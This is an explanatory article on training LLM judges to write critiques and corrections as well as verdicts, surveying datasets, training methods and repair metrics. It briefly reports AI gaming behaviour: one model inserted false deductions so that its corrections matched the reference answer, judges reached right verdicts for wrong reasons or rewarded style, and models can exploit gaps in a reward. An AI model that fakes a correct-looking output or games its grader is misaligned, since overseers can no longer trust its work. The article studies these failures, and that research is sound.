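# Training judge models to correct flawed answers as well as score them

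## Judge models, verdicts, critiques and corrections

A judge model is a large language model that evaluates other language models' answers. It takes a question and one or more answers, and gives a verdict, often with written reasoning. It is also called an evaluator or a critic, and sometimes a generative reward model when its verdicts are used to train another model.

Judge models came into use because the alternatives were poor. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words an answer shares with a reference text, so they work poorly when a question has many acceptable answers. Human graders do better, but they are slow and expensive, and Wolfe notes in *Finetuning LLM Judges for Evaluation* that agreement among them can be low. The first judges were general-purpose models such as GPT-4, prompted to grade answers. Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a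 narrower set of examples, came soon after. Wolfe describes an early experiment with Vicuna-13B, an open model that struggled with the grading template and strongly favored answers in one position. Researchers trained it on 20,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers. Its accuracy rose a lot and its position bias shrank, though GPT-4 still performed better.

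Each of those votes recorded a win, a loss or a tie, with no explanation. Most training data for judges still looks like that. Some data sets also include a written critique of the answer, and sometimes a corrected version of it. Researchers who work on correction data study whether this extra material makes a judge better, and in what ways.

### Where judges work and what they return

Ranking is the simplest use of a judge model. A model writes several answers to a question, and the judge picks the one the user gets. This is usually called best-of-N sampling, and Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it leaves the answering model unchanged. It can work very well when answers can be checked. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) report in *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* that their judge, FARE-20B, selects answers to the competition problems in the MATH collection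 almost as well as a selector with the answer key would.

Filtering starts the same way, but developers then train the answering model on the answers that the judge rated highest. This is called rejection sampling, and according to Lambert it usually involves 10 to 30 or more candidate answers per question.

A judge can also supply rewards during training. The model writes new answers, the judge scores them, and the scores guide the next update. If the judge overrates some kind of answer, the model drifts toward it. Coarse scores are also a problem. A common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of answers to each question and learns from the differences in reward within the group. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) gives the example of eight answers, of which six receive 0.8, one 0.6 and one 0. Of the 28 possible pairs, 15 are ties, which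 give no information about which answer to prefer. Even so, when Xu and colleagues replaced a program that only matches answer strings with one of their judges, the model they trained on its rewards improved by up to 14.1%.

The verdict takes one of three forms: a score, say from 1 to 5; a right-or-wrong label; or a choice between two answers. The survey *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) also includes rankings of longer lists. Choices between two answers tend to be more stable than scores, according to Wolfe, since the judge has something to compare with, but they suffer from position bias. A common precaution is to run the judge twice with the order swapped and record a tie if the results disagree. Choosing between two answers suits factual questions badly, since an answer is usually either correct or not. The judge can pick a winner when both answers are wrong,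 so its choice may not show that an answer needs correcting, as a right-or-wrong label would.

Xu and colleagues define judging as a function that takes a triple (*p*, *q*, *R*) of grading instructions, question and answers, and returns a pair (*c*, *j*) of critique and judgment, where *c* may be empty. A judge that also rewrites the answer needs a third output for the correction.

### One training record, with and without its correction

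The table shows an invented record for a flawed arithmetic answer, and beside it what verdict-only training keeps.

| Part | Full record | Verdict-only record |
|---|---|---|
| Question | A bakery bakes 12 trays of 15 rolls and sells 130 rolls. How many rolls are left? | The same |
| Answer | 12 × 15 = 170. 170 − 130 = 40. There are 40 rolls left. | The same |
| Verdict | Wrong | Wrong |
| Critique | The multiplication is wrong: 12 × 15 is 180, not 170. The subtraction is the right operation but starts from a wrong total. Redo the first step and subtract again. | Nothing |
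| Correction | 12 × 15 = 180. 180 − 130 = 50. There are 50 rolls left. | Nothing |

The first two sentences of the critique here are a diagnosis, and the last is advice. Real data sets divide this material in different ways. *CriticGen* (Du, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) stores the diagnosis and the advice as separate fields, next to a score from 0 to 5, the criterion behind the score, and a refined answer. GPT-5 supplied everything from the criterion onward, and about 1.2 million records remained after filtering. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a critique of each step in turn, a verdict that includes the number of the first faulty step (step 1 in the bakery case), and a correction.

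Verdict-only records are the most common because, where an answer key exists, a program can label millions of answers right or wrong. Xu and colleagues built much of their set of 2.5 million training samples this way, drawing up to 20 answers per question from a dozen models and grading each against the known answer. No comparable key exists for critiques, and Xu and colleagues note that evaluator data sets typically lack critiques.

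A judge can still write critiques under verdict-only training. Developers often let it reason in writing but check only the verdict, so the data doesn't show what a good critique of the bakery answer would look like. In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured what happens to the reasoning. Their judge compares two answers on several criteria, gives a verdict on each criterion, and then chooses a winner. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final choice raised its accuracy from 72.75% to 74.93%. Over the same training, the accuracy of the verdicts on individual criteria fell from 58.62% to 54.28%, measured against references that the researchers derived from human feedback. The changes are modest and come from one data set, but they fit the researchers' explanation that a model can pick the winner on length or style and fill in the criteria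 to match.

### Two designs under one name

In papers on judge models, "refining" or "correcting" an answer can have two quite different meanings, and readers who confuse them can easily misread the results.

In one design, the judge writes the correction itself. Tang and colleagues' model works through a solution step by step, labels it right or wrong, and then completes it correctly from the first error onward. Du and colleagues' model outputs a score, a reason, a suggestion and a refined answer in one pass.

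In the other design, the judge only gives advice, and another model rewrites the answer. The training records in *RefCritic* (2025) contain a problem, an answer, reasoning, a right-or-wrong judgment and suggestions for refinement, but no corrected answer; the model that wrote the original answer has to produce one. *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses three models, one to answer, one to give feedback and one to edit. Its data set includes corrections by human annotators, but the editing model trains on those, and the judge trains only on the feedback.

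What a good correction shows depends on whether the judge or a separate reviser writes it. If the judge rewrites the bakery answer itself and arrives at 50 rolls, it can evidently solve the problem, but its critique may not have helped, since the judge may have multiplied 12 by 15 afresh. Using a separate reviser tests the critique more cleanly, because the critique is all that the reviser receives from the judge. Even then, the reviser may have succeeded because it was a second attempt and not because of the critique, so the experiment needs to compare the result with the same reviser's work when it has no critique or one from another source.

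*CompassJudger-2* (2025) tests whether its judge model's critiques help other models more than those of a rival judge, RISE-Judge-Qwen2.5-7B. Several models revised their own answers, once with critiques from each judge. All of them improved with the CompassJudger-2 critiques, whereas the rival's critiques often lowered their scores. The models had the same chance to revise in both conditions, so the difference must come from the critiques, and bad critiques can make answers worse.

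Xu and colleagues keep their judges from writing their own solutions as reference answers, because a wrong reference can badly degrade the verdict and solving a problem is generally harder than evaluating a solution to it.

### Three ways to train a judge

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate a target text. Developers give the model an input and the target, and training raises the probability of each successive token (a word or piece of a word) in the target. For the bakery record, the input is the question and the flawed answer. The target is either the verdict alone, "wrong", or the verdict with the critique and the correction. The longer target also provides many more tokens of training per record. If it produces a better judge, the gain may come from the critique, the correction or the extra training, and developers would need a further experiment to distinguish these explanations.

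Preference optimization trains on pairs of outputs for the same input, one chosen and one rejected, such as the critique in the table and a critique that approves of 170. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the best-known method, direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses a simple loss and no reinforcement learning. Training widens the gap between the probabilities of the two outputs. Lambert notes that both probabilities often fall, with the rejected output's falling further. The judge therefore learns which of two evaluations is better, which is weaker guidance than a text to copy but includes examples of what to avoid.

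In reinforcement learning, the judge writes its own evaluations instead of learning from target texts. A reward function scores each evaluation, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The simplest reward for the bakery answer is 1 if the judge's verdict is "wrong" and 0 otherwise. A more demanding reward depends on whether a reviser gets 50 after reading the critique. Developers often add a penalty that keeps the judge close to its starting point, because a reward only approximates what they want and a model can learn to exploit the difference.

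These methods overlap in practice. Xu and colleagues, for example, have their judge write four evaluations of each sample. They then discard those with an incorrect verdict and fine-tune the judge on one of the rest. This is supervised training, but on texts that the judge wrote itself and that were filtered by verdict.

### Measuring verdicts and repairs

Verdict accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the truth or the human label. *MM-CRITIC* (2025), a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, defines it for right-or-wrong verdicts as the share of answers the model labels correctly, and for comparisons as the share of pairs in which the model picks the better answer. For scores on a scale, researchers usually report the correlation with human scores instead.

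This number does not settle whether the feedback is any use. The judges in *RefCritic* that had gone through supervised fine-tuning gave far better verdicts than models that criticised their own work, and yet their advice improved the revised answers only marginally. Two further measures cover the revision. The repair rate is the share of wrong answers that become right after revision, and the spoiling rate is the share of right answers that become wrong. (All three measures follow those that Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, use for a judge with a separate reviser.) If a share *p* of the answers is right at the start, the share after revision is

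*p* + (1 − *p*) × repair rate − *p* × spoiling rate.

An invented example shows how the numbers interact. Of 1,000 answers, 600 are right. The judge flags 90% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones. Only flagged answers go to the reviser, which corrects 30% of the flagged wrong answers and makes 25% of the flagged right ones wrong. In the last column, the judge flags 60% of the right answers instead of 20%, and the other rates stay the same.

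| | Judge flags 20% of right answers | Judge flags 60% of right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged, of 400 | 360 | 360 |
| Right answers flagged, of 600 | 120 | 360 |
| Verdict accuracy | (360 + 480) / 1,000 = 84% | (360 + 240) / 1,000 = 60% |
| Wrong answers repaired | 108 | 108 |
| Right answers spoiled | 30 | 90 |
| Repair rate | 108 / 400 = 27% | 27% |
| Spoiling rate | 30 / 600 = 5% | 90 / 600 = 15% |
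| Right answers after revision | 678 | 618 |

The reviser is equally skilled in both columns and the judge catches the same errors, so false alarms alone cut the gain from 78 answers to 18. The 108 repairs are 30% of the flagged wrong answers, 27% of all wrong answers and 10.8% of all answers. Comparing two papers means little unless the reader knows which of these percentages each one reports.

A judge that approves everything would also reach a verdict accuracy of 60% on this set, but its gain would be zero, so accuracy is worth reporting separately for right and wrong answers. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) does this for a model that criticises its own reasoning as it goes. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, a version trained without a reward for its critiques recognised 93.9% of its correct work but only 31.6% of its incorrect work. After supervised training alone, the model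 called 4% of its work wrong when 29% was wrong. A reward for accurate critiques raised the share it called wrong to 21%.

Whether revision helps also depends on how many of the original answers are right. If the more careful judge from the table is given 1,000 answers, 900 of them right, it flags 90 of the 100 wrong answers and 180 of the right ones. The same reviser repairs 27 of the flagged wrong answers and spoils 45 of the flagged right ones. Verdict accuracy is still 81%, but the number of right answers drops from 900 to 882. At these rates, revision does more harm than good once more than about 84% of the original answers are right, so the same judge can improve a weak model's answers and make a strong model's worse.

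Repair and spoiling rates require an answer key. Without one, researchers have to use another judge to assess whether the revision is an improvement. Du and colleagues report that revision improved 73.17% of answers and left 93.28% no worse. Both figures rest on scores from GPT-5, which rated the original and refined answers on the same criterion, and an answer can gain a point on a criterion such as clarity without going from wrong to right. GPT-5 had also written the refined answers in the training data, so it may have been grading work in its own style.

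## What a correction tells a judge that a verdict does not

A right-or-wrong label carries at most one bit of information, and less when most answers get the same label. If 90% of the answers in a training set are right, the average label carries about 0.47 bits. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) complained that labelers of human preference data typically spend several minutes comparing two answers to add a single bit to the training set.

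If the bakery answer is labelled only "wrong", the error could be in the multiplication, the subtraction or the reading of the question. A judge in training has to work out which from many other examples. If the corrected answer keeps the original method, the first line that differs is the faulty one, and the new line shows what belongs there. In a solution of 13 steps, the position of the first error alone gives up to 3.7 bits of information.

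Models can use this information, at least when it is included in their input. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, gave six models wrong solutions to math problems and asked for the first faulty step. Each model received the student's solution alone, with the reference solution, or with a corrected version of the student's solution that the model had written itself with access to the reference solution. The table shows, for four of the models, the share of first errors located in 1,002 solutions to grade-school problems.

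| Model | Student's solution only | With reference solution | With corrected solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 42.5% | 49.5% | 61.3% |
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 63.6% | 64.6% |
| LearnLM-1.5-Pro | 54.9% | 64.1% | 63.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 45.0% | 30.4% | 19.1% |

For most models the correction helped more than the reference solution, probably because the reference often takes a different route. In one example the student takes six steps and introduces an unknown, while the reference takes three steps and uses no unknown, so the two are hard to match up. On a second set of harder problems, Llama3.1-405B rose from 24.1% to 39.5% with the reference and to 47.9% with the correction. The last row of the table differs from this pattern and is discussed below. All of these models could see the correction while they judged, so this experiment can't show whether a judge trained on corrections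 locates errors better without them.

### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

A judge that learns from labels alone gets full credit for a correct verdict even when its reasoning is wrong. In *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked graduate students to read critiques that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct had written of solutions to MATH problems. The verdict was correct in 81.3% of cases, but nearly a third of those correct verdicts (26.0% of all cases) came with a bad critique, which missed the real error in a wrong solution or found an imaginary one in a right solution. This fits the *RefCritic* result that accurate judges can give advice of little use.

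Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, found the same thing in comparisons between two answers. In one case, the answers were sets of advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. Human experts preferred the second set, mainly because the first left out the product's name and broke the limit. OpenAI's o3-mini also chose the second set, but it praised the emoji and a heading that announced the ads were under 100 characters. It matched none of the experts' four points, while the larger o3 matched three. Reinforcement learning on verdicts alone made a judge's reasons worse. On average, the share of expert points it recovered fell from 25% to 21%, and the share of its reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%.

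When the researchers also rewarded the judge for matching the experts' reasons, the share recovered rose to 37%. This gain came from critiques, since nobody in the experiment corrected an answer, so corrections are not the only way to fix bad reasons. Corrections may require less human work, however, because this reward required human-written reasons for every pair, while a correction requires only an answer key.

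Suppose a judge correctly rejects the bakery answer but gives the wrong reason, that the 130 rolls should be added. A correction that follows this critique gives 170 + 130 = 300, and a program can catch the mistake by comparing 300 with the correct answer, 50, without reading the critique. Critiques are hard to grade. In the study by Saunders and colleagues, labelers who compared critiques agreed about 75% of the time, no more often than when they compared the answers.

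A failed correction is decent evidence that something went wrong in the critique or the rewriting, but a successful one is weaker evidence that the critique was sound, since the judge may have corrected the answer without using it.

### The OpenAI experiments of 2022

Much of this reasoning goes back to Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI, who trained models to write answers, judge them, criticise them and correct them. The main task was to summarise what a passage says about a given topic. Labelers listed the flaws in model-written summaries, and for many critiques they also wrote a revised summary that addressed the flaw. The training set for this task held 31,279 verdicts on whether a summary had any flaw, 15,277 critiques, 14,323 corrections and 41,724 verdicts on whether a critique was helpful. The researchers removed the critique from half of the correction records so that the model also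 learned to improve an answer without one (direct refinement).

The model's critiques helped people find flaws. When a labeler had deliberately hidden a flaw in a summary, other labelers found it 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% of the time without them.

Every model trained on the whole mixture, so the study can't show whether the corrections improved the critiques. The researchers did test whether critiques improved corrections, by having the model revise its own summaries with and without a critique. The model could keep its first summary if its own verdict score favored that version. Revising with a critique clearly beat revising without one only when the model wrote several critiques and used the one it scored as most helpful. Small models gained little or nothing from either kind of revision.

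Selection also takes computation. Instead of writing eight critiques to get one good revision, a model could have written eight direct revisions and kept the one with the best verdict score. That baseline was at least competitive with the critique-guided revisions and possibly better, though the results were noisy, so the critiques may have added nothing for the same amount of computation. Later studies that compare a critique-guided revision only with the original answer do not rule this out.

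A strong reviser can fix many flaws without feedback. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a large model resolved 70% of the issues in a naturalistic data set without feedback and 89% with it, while a small model went from 26% to 53%. The feedback did not come from a trained judge, so the size of the gain doesn't carry over to judges' critiques. But without the 70% baseline, the 89% repair rate would make the feedback seem more useful than it was.

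### Flaws that a model detects but does not describe

Saunders and colleagues also asked whether a model can put into words everything it detects. Their generator-discriminator-critique framework compares three abilities on one scale:

- G is the average quality of the answers a model writes.
- D is the quality when the model writes two answers and keeps the one its own verdict score prefers.
- C is the quality when the model writes two answers and a critique of each, a person rates how valid and severe each critique is, and the answer with the less serious critique wins.

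If quality is measured as the win rate against the model's ordinary answers, G is 0.5 by definition, and perfect selection from two answers gives 0.75. A positive gap between discrimination and critique, D − C, suggests that the model uses something in its verdicts that it leaves out of its critiques.

The gap was positive on summaries and a logic puzzle, but negative on addition and reading comprehension. On summaries, it stayed roughly constant across model sizes. The researchers suspect that their method explains the negative gaps. Someone checks each critique before it counts, so C benefits from a test against the truth that D lacks. A positive gap is also ambiguous, because a model might recognise a careless labeler's writing style and mark the summary down without noticing any particular flaw.

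The gap suggests another argument for corrections. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a person who knows how to smile for a photograph but can't explain why someone else's smile looks false. That person can demonstrate the correction without being able to write the critique. Likewise, a judge might learn something from a rewritten answer, or express something by rewriting one, that neither it nor a labeler could explain. This is plausible, but the framework's three measurements don't include corrections, so the experiments don't test it.

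### Grading a critique by its correction

*RealCritic* bases a benchmark on the answer-key argument. A model receives a question and another model's solution, criticises the solution step by step, stops at the first error and rewrites it from there. The model's score is the share of its final answers that are right. The benchmark has 2,093 solutions from eight data sets, and about half are right, so a model that changed nothing would score about 50%. The researchers also had each model solve the same problems from scratch.

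| Model | Solving from scratch | After critique and correction of another model's solution |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 56.0% | 55.8% |
| Mistral-Large | 58.9% | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 67.6% | 58.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.0% | 57.2% |
| GPT-4o | 58.6% | 55.1% |
| o1-mini | 59.3% | 65.6% |

All six models repaired more solutions than they spoiled. Yet four of the six would have scored higher by ignoring the solution and solving the problem themselves. The balance varied a lot by subject. On easy science and arithmetic questions, repairs added 30 to 45 percentage points, out of about 50 possible. On two sets of specialist questions, the models lost 15 to 30 points by spoiling correct solutions.

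The same model writes both the critique and the correction in this test, so the score partly reflects how well it can solve the problem. When Tang and colleagues used only wrong solutions, three models corrected 74% to 85% of those to grade-school problems and less than 20% of those to olympiad problems. One would expect roughly these results from the models' ability to solve such problems, whatever the quality of their critiques. The researchers checked for models that solve first and criticise afterward, and a manual review of 100 outputs found that 98% followed the required procedure. But an output can follow the procedure even if the correction doesn't depend on the critique.

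Using a separate reviser removes that problem but introduces another. In *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) passed judges' critiques back to the models that had written the answers. Each model could revise up to nine times, and the judge then picked the best version. They compared this version with the results of two methods that use less compute: taking the model's default answer, and having the judge pick from ten independent answers. They expressed the comparison as a ratio, where a value above 1 would mean that revision beat both. The six judges' average ratios ranged from 0.94 to just under 1.

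The critiques are part of the problem. Zhou and colleagues read more than 100 revisions and found that some judges gave wrong answers high scores for being easy to follow, and some criticized the style of right answers, which led the reviser to make them wrong. These judges date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

But revisers also differ. Given critiques from the same judges, Llama 8B went through far more rounds of revision than the other three models. *Feedback Friction* (2025) reports that models resist outside feedback. The researchers could not explain why, even after considering the model's confidence, its familiarity with the data and the complexity of the reasoning. A low repair rate can therefore mean that the reviser failed to use a good critique. It is fairer to compare two judges' critiques with the same reviser, as *CompassJudger-2* does, although a different reviser may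 still change the ranking.

### Reasons to leave corrections out

Correcting an answer can be harder than judging it. A judge can reject a proof because one step is invalid without being able to prove the theorem. If the training data requires a correction anyway, the judge has to attempt something beyond its ability. The repair rates on olympiad problems in *RealCritic* suggest that this happens often on hard problems.

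This doesn't always hold, though. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) found that the models they tested were poor at locating mistakes, but once the researchers supplied the location, correction improved results on all five reasoning tasks. The bakery problem is similar, since anyone who knows that the first step is wrong can redo it. On such tasks, correcting the error takes little extra work once it is found, so the judge needs more practice at finding it.

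Another objection concerns the arithmetic of supervised training. The usual loss averages over all *T* tokens in the target text *y*, given the input *x*:

*L* = −(1/*T*) × Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁).

If the verdict is one token and the critique and correction total 99, the verdict contributes 1% of the terms in the loss. The judge can therefore lower its loss substantially by imitating the phrasing of corrections without changing its verdicts. The training of the SFR-Judge models was meant to remedy this problem. We can't tell from the formula alone how much harm it does. Some of the other 99 tokens, such as those that name the faulty step, also teach the model to judge.

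A wrong correction can teach an error, and this objection has the most worrying evidence behind it. In the experiment by Srivatsa and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B-Math located 45.0% of first errors without help and only 19.1% with its own corrections. A manual check of 90 corrections from all the models found that about 70% of this model's were correct, against more than 93% for most of the others. It often left the student's first error in place and inserted false deductions later so that the final answer matched the reference. These corrections would have passed a check of the final answer. The model got at least one of the same steps right when it solved the problem on its own, so lack of skill does not fully explain the failures.

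Bad corrections don't explain the entire drop, because the model had already fallen to 30.4% with the correct reference solution. Their effect was clearer on the harder problems, where the model rose from 21.9% alone to 28.5% with the reference, but fell back to 21.5% with the corrections. These effects occurred during judging. Supervised training on such records could do more lasting damage, because it would teach the judge to copy the false steps.

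### Better verdicts and better training

Even if corrections improve a judge's verdicts, the judge may not become more useful to the models that learn from it. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* tests the link between verdict quality and usefulness for training on medical and scientific questions that have no answer key. The researchers changed only the instructions given to two judges, for example asking for a true-or-false verdict on each criterion or for a rating from 0 to 10. They then trained two small models with GRPO on the resulting rewards.

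Training with ratings produced the better model in 10 of 16 comparisons, and in 7 of 8 when GPT-OSS-20B, the stronger judge, gave the ratings. Yet that judge's ratings were less accurate than its true-or-false verdicts in all four settings. The ratings probably worked better in training because they produce fewer ties. Accuracy and training results favored different methods even though GPT-OSS-120B helped set the reference verdicts and also graded the trained models, which should have made the two measures agree more.

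Asking for a critique after the verdict gave the best or joint-best training result in 12 of 16 comparisons. This is a little odd, because a judge writes its output in order, so a later critique can't change the verdict. The advantage over asking for the verdict alone must come from the changed instructions or from chance, and many of the differences are small.

The same study also used judges to guide revision. One round of feedback raised the average score in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points, and Qwen3-30B-A3B was the more helpful judge in every matched comparison. The study measured these gains against the first answer and did not include direct refinement as a baseline. Unlike the answering model, the judge had seen the grading criteria when it chose what to improve, so part of the gain may come from hints about those criteria.

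## Corrections written by people

Many questions people ask chatbots have no answer key, so someone has to show what a good correction looks like. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA hired more than 7,000 annotators from over 80 countries to do this for HelpSteer3, the data set behind the three-model system described earlier.

### How HelpSteer3 collected feedback and edits

The prompts came from public collections of chatbot conversations and cover general questions, science, programming and 13 languages other than English. For each prompt, the researchers sampled two answers from a pool of 17 models of very different sizes, so that the data would include mistakes from both weak and strong models.

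Three to five annotators then wrote feedback on each answer, without help from language models. Each annotator began with a verdict on a fixed scale, from "not helpful" to "perfectly helpful", and explained it in 2 to 10 sentences. The researchers kept the feedback from the three annotators whose verdicts agreed most, because outliers tended to be mistaken. If even those three disagreed widely, the researchers dropped the item.

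Before sending answers to editors, the researchers removed those that most annotators found perfectly helpful, which needed no correction, and those that most found not helpful, which an editor would have had to rewrite from scratch. The corrections therefore cover answers of middling quality and include no cases where the right decision was to change nothing.

A separate group of annotators edited the remaining answers. They had to follow the feedback and write a summary of their changes. A language model compared each summary with the feedback, and the researchers removed any feedback that the editor seemed to have ignored. This left an average of 2.3 pieces of feedback per edit. The work produced three training sets:

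- 81,642 answers with feedback, for training a judge (the feedback model)
- 14,461 answers with feedback and an edited version, for training a reviser (the edit model)
- 3,274 answers with feedback, a good edit and a bad edit, for training a model to tell the two apart

Fewer than one in five of the answers with feedback therefore have a correction.

The bad edits are left over from early on, when many editors ignored the feedback and changed whatever they thought needed changing. The researchers looked into these disagreements and found that the feedback was right more often than the editor. They blame the incentives, since an editor who accepts that an answer has a serious flaw then has to fix it. Bad edits shortened answers by 122 characters on average, while good edits lengthened them by 33.

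In one example, the prompt was "Tourism marriage" and the answer listed eight points about weddings abroad. An annotator wrote that the point about "unique experiences" was too generic to include. The good edit removes only that point. The bad edit also drops a point about the local economy and adds advice about vendors' prices and about marrying legally at home first. The bad edit is worse training data, even if some readers might prefer it, because a model can't learn from it which changes the feedback required.

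### Why the edit model copied its input

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on the feedback to make the feedback model, and separately on the edits to make the edit model. The edit model returned about 30% of answers unchanged, even when the feedback described clear flaws. This behavior did not come from the editors' work, because they never returned an unchanged answer.

Wang and colleagues suspect that the problem comes from the loss used in supervised training, which is averaged over tokens. In the bakery example, 11 of the correction's 15 numbers, signs and words are unchanged from the flawed answer. A model can get those 11 right by copying, without learning anything about the error. When a long answer has one bad sentence, copying gets nearly everything right.

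Always choosing the most probable next token, as the NVIDIA researchers had their edit model do, can make this worse. Suppose an answer has 20 sentences and human editors change each one with a probability of 20%. A model that has learned these odds perfectly gives the answer about a 1% chance of being left unchanged. But at the start of each sentence, it gives copying an 80% probability, so if it always chose the most probable token, it would copy all 20 sentences. Specific feedback should help, because it identifies which sentence to change.

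Wadhwa, Zhao and colleagues (2024) ran into the same failure in *Learning to Refine with Fine-Grained Natural Language Feedback*, when they fine-tuned two models to improve summaries directly, without feedback. One changed only 20% of the summaries and the other only 5%. A model they trained to write critiques similarly learned to predict "no error", so judges are at risk of this failure too.

NVIDIA's remedy was to score whole edits instead of single tokens. The researchers used the 3,274 items to train a reward model, which gives each edit a score *r*. Each item supplied two pairs: the good edit against the bad one, and the good edit against an unchanged copy. For each pair, training minimizes

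−log σ(*r*(good edit) − *r*(worse edit)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the good edit's score pulls ahead.

In the reinforcement learning that followed, the edit model wrote four edits of each answer, and the algorithm compared each edit's score with the average of the other three. If three edits score 2 and the fourth, a copy, scores −2, the copy is 4 points below the others' average, and training makes it less likely. After 45 updates, the plain copying had stopped. The reward model learned from pairs alone and writes no critiques, so a reward model trained only on verdicts was enough to stop the plain copying.

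### What the feedback and the edits each added

The main tests used answers by Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct on two benchmarks. Arena Hard has 500 difficult prompts, more than half of them about programming, and AlpacaEval has 805 easier ones. On both, a GPT-4 model compares each answer with one from an older model, and the score is the win rate in percent. AlpacaEval also corrects for length, because its grader tends to pick longer answers.

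| Source of feedback | Editor | AlpacaEval | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 57.6 | 85.0 |
| Answering model | Answering model | 64.6 | 84.6 |
| Feedback model | Answering model | 66.2 | 85.4 |
| Feedback model | Edit model, imitation only | 64.4 | 86.4 |
| Feedback model | Edit model, with reinforcement learning | 62.8 | 87.0 |
| None | Edit model trained without feedback | 67.4 | 84.5 |

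On Arena Hard, the full system beats the unedited answers by 2 points. The middle rows roughly show where the improvement comes from. Replacing the answering model's own feedback with the feedback model's adds 0.8 points, which is the effect of training on human critiques. Using an editor trained on human corrections adds another 1.0, and reinforcement learning adds 0.6. Each score has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so no single step's gain is certain.

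To test whether the edit model needs feedback, the researchers trained it on the same edits with the feedback removed (last row). This version also had no reinforcement learning, so the fair comparison is with the imitation-only model, which scored 86.4 on Arena Hard against 84.5 for the version without feedback. On hard prompts, editing without feedback was no better than leaving the answer alone. On AlpacaEval, the model without feedback scored highest of all, with 67.4. Wang and colleagues conclude that feedback helps with hard tasks, where an editor needs to know what to fix, and isn't needed for simple ones. That seems plausible, although the error margins of the two Arena Hard scores overlap.

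Weaker models gained much more. Arena Hard scores rose from 62.4 to 74.8 for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and from 47.5 to 76.2 for Gemma-2-27B. Neither test included editing without feedback, though, and the model that rewrote Gemma's answers was much larger and could probably have improved them unaided. The size of the feedback and edit models mattered a lot, and good human data evidently doesn't make up for weak ones. When the researchers trained 8-billion-parameter versions without reinforcement learning, the pair lowered the Arena Hard score of Llama-3.1-8B from 18.3 to 15.8 and that of the Nemotron model from 85.0 to 83.9.

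The OpenAI experiments of 2022 raised the question of whether the extra computation would be better used to generate more answers. Here the results favor feedback. Picking the best of 16 answers with a reward model scored 88.5 on Arena Hard. Generating 8 answers, editing each with 16 useful pieces of feedback and picking the best scored 91.0, with about the same number of generated tokens. The system's headline score of 92.7 isn't comparable with the 88.5 because a better model picked the winner. The researchers did not repeat OpenAI's test of using the same computation for edits without feedback.

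Much of what the feedback model wrote was praise, and only about two of the three pieces of feedback that the editor normally received contained anything to act on. To get 16 useful pieces, the researchers sampled up to 64 per answer and ranked them by how many words such as "however" and "lack" they contained.

Because GPT-4 models graded the benchmarks, the team also ran a small human comparison of the scaled-up system with the original model. Three annotators compared the two answers to each of 50 general prompts, and the researchers excluded prompts with invalid answers, leaving 44. The system's answer was better in 16 cases, worse in 7 and about the same in 21. Most of the differences were slight. If the two were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 7 would still occur about 9% of the time. The system also chose among several answers, so the comparison is weak evidence about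 the edits themselves.

### Whether human feedback improves verdicts

All of these experiments test whether the final answers get better. They don't test whether the verdicts are accurate, even though the feedback model opens every critique with one. The judge also never trained on the corrections, so the experiments can't show how training on human corrections affects a judge.

NVIDIA released the verdict data separately. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 40,000 human preferences between answers. Reward models trained on these preferences scored 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, two benchmarks that mostly test whether a judge can pick the correct answer.

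An earlier NVIDIA experiment suggests that adding people's reasons to the training data can lower a judge's accuracy. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) trained one judge to write a human-style justification before its choice and another to output only the choice. The first scored 88.1% on the benchmark RewardBench, and the second scored 90.0%. The training set had fewer than 7,000 comparisons, and the researchers warn that larger or more structured data might give a different result.

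Later work used human feedback more effectively by changing its form. In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used a language model to turn HelpSteer3's feedback into yes-or-no verdicts on specific principles, such as whether the code is readable. They kept only the principles on which the annotators agreed, about 33,000. A judge trained on these verdicts scored 76.3% on JudgeBench, compared with 68.9% for a reward model trained on preferences between the same answers and 71.4% for a judge trained only on whether each answer was helpful.

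However, much of that gain depends on the researchers telling the judge at test time which principle to apply to each category of question. When they told it to apply "accuracy of information" to every category, its score fell to 70.9%, slightly below that of the judge trained on helpfulness alone.

Human critiques can also serve as a standard for grading a judge's own critiques during reinforcement learning. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) both did this with HelpSteer3 and got more accurate verdicts than from rewarding the verdict alone. Neither these studies nor *RLBFF* used the 14,461 edited answers, so this line of work has not tested whether people's corrections also improve a judge.

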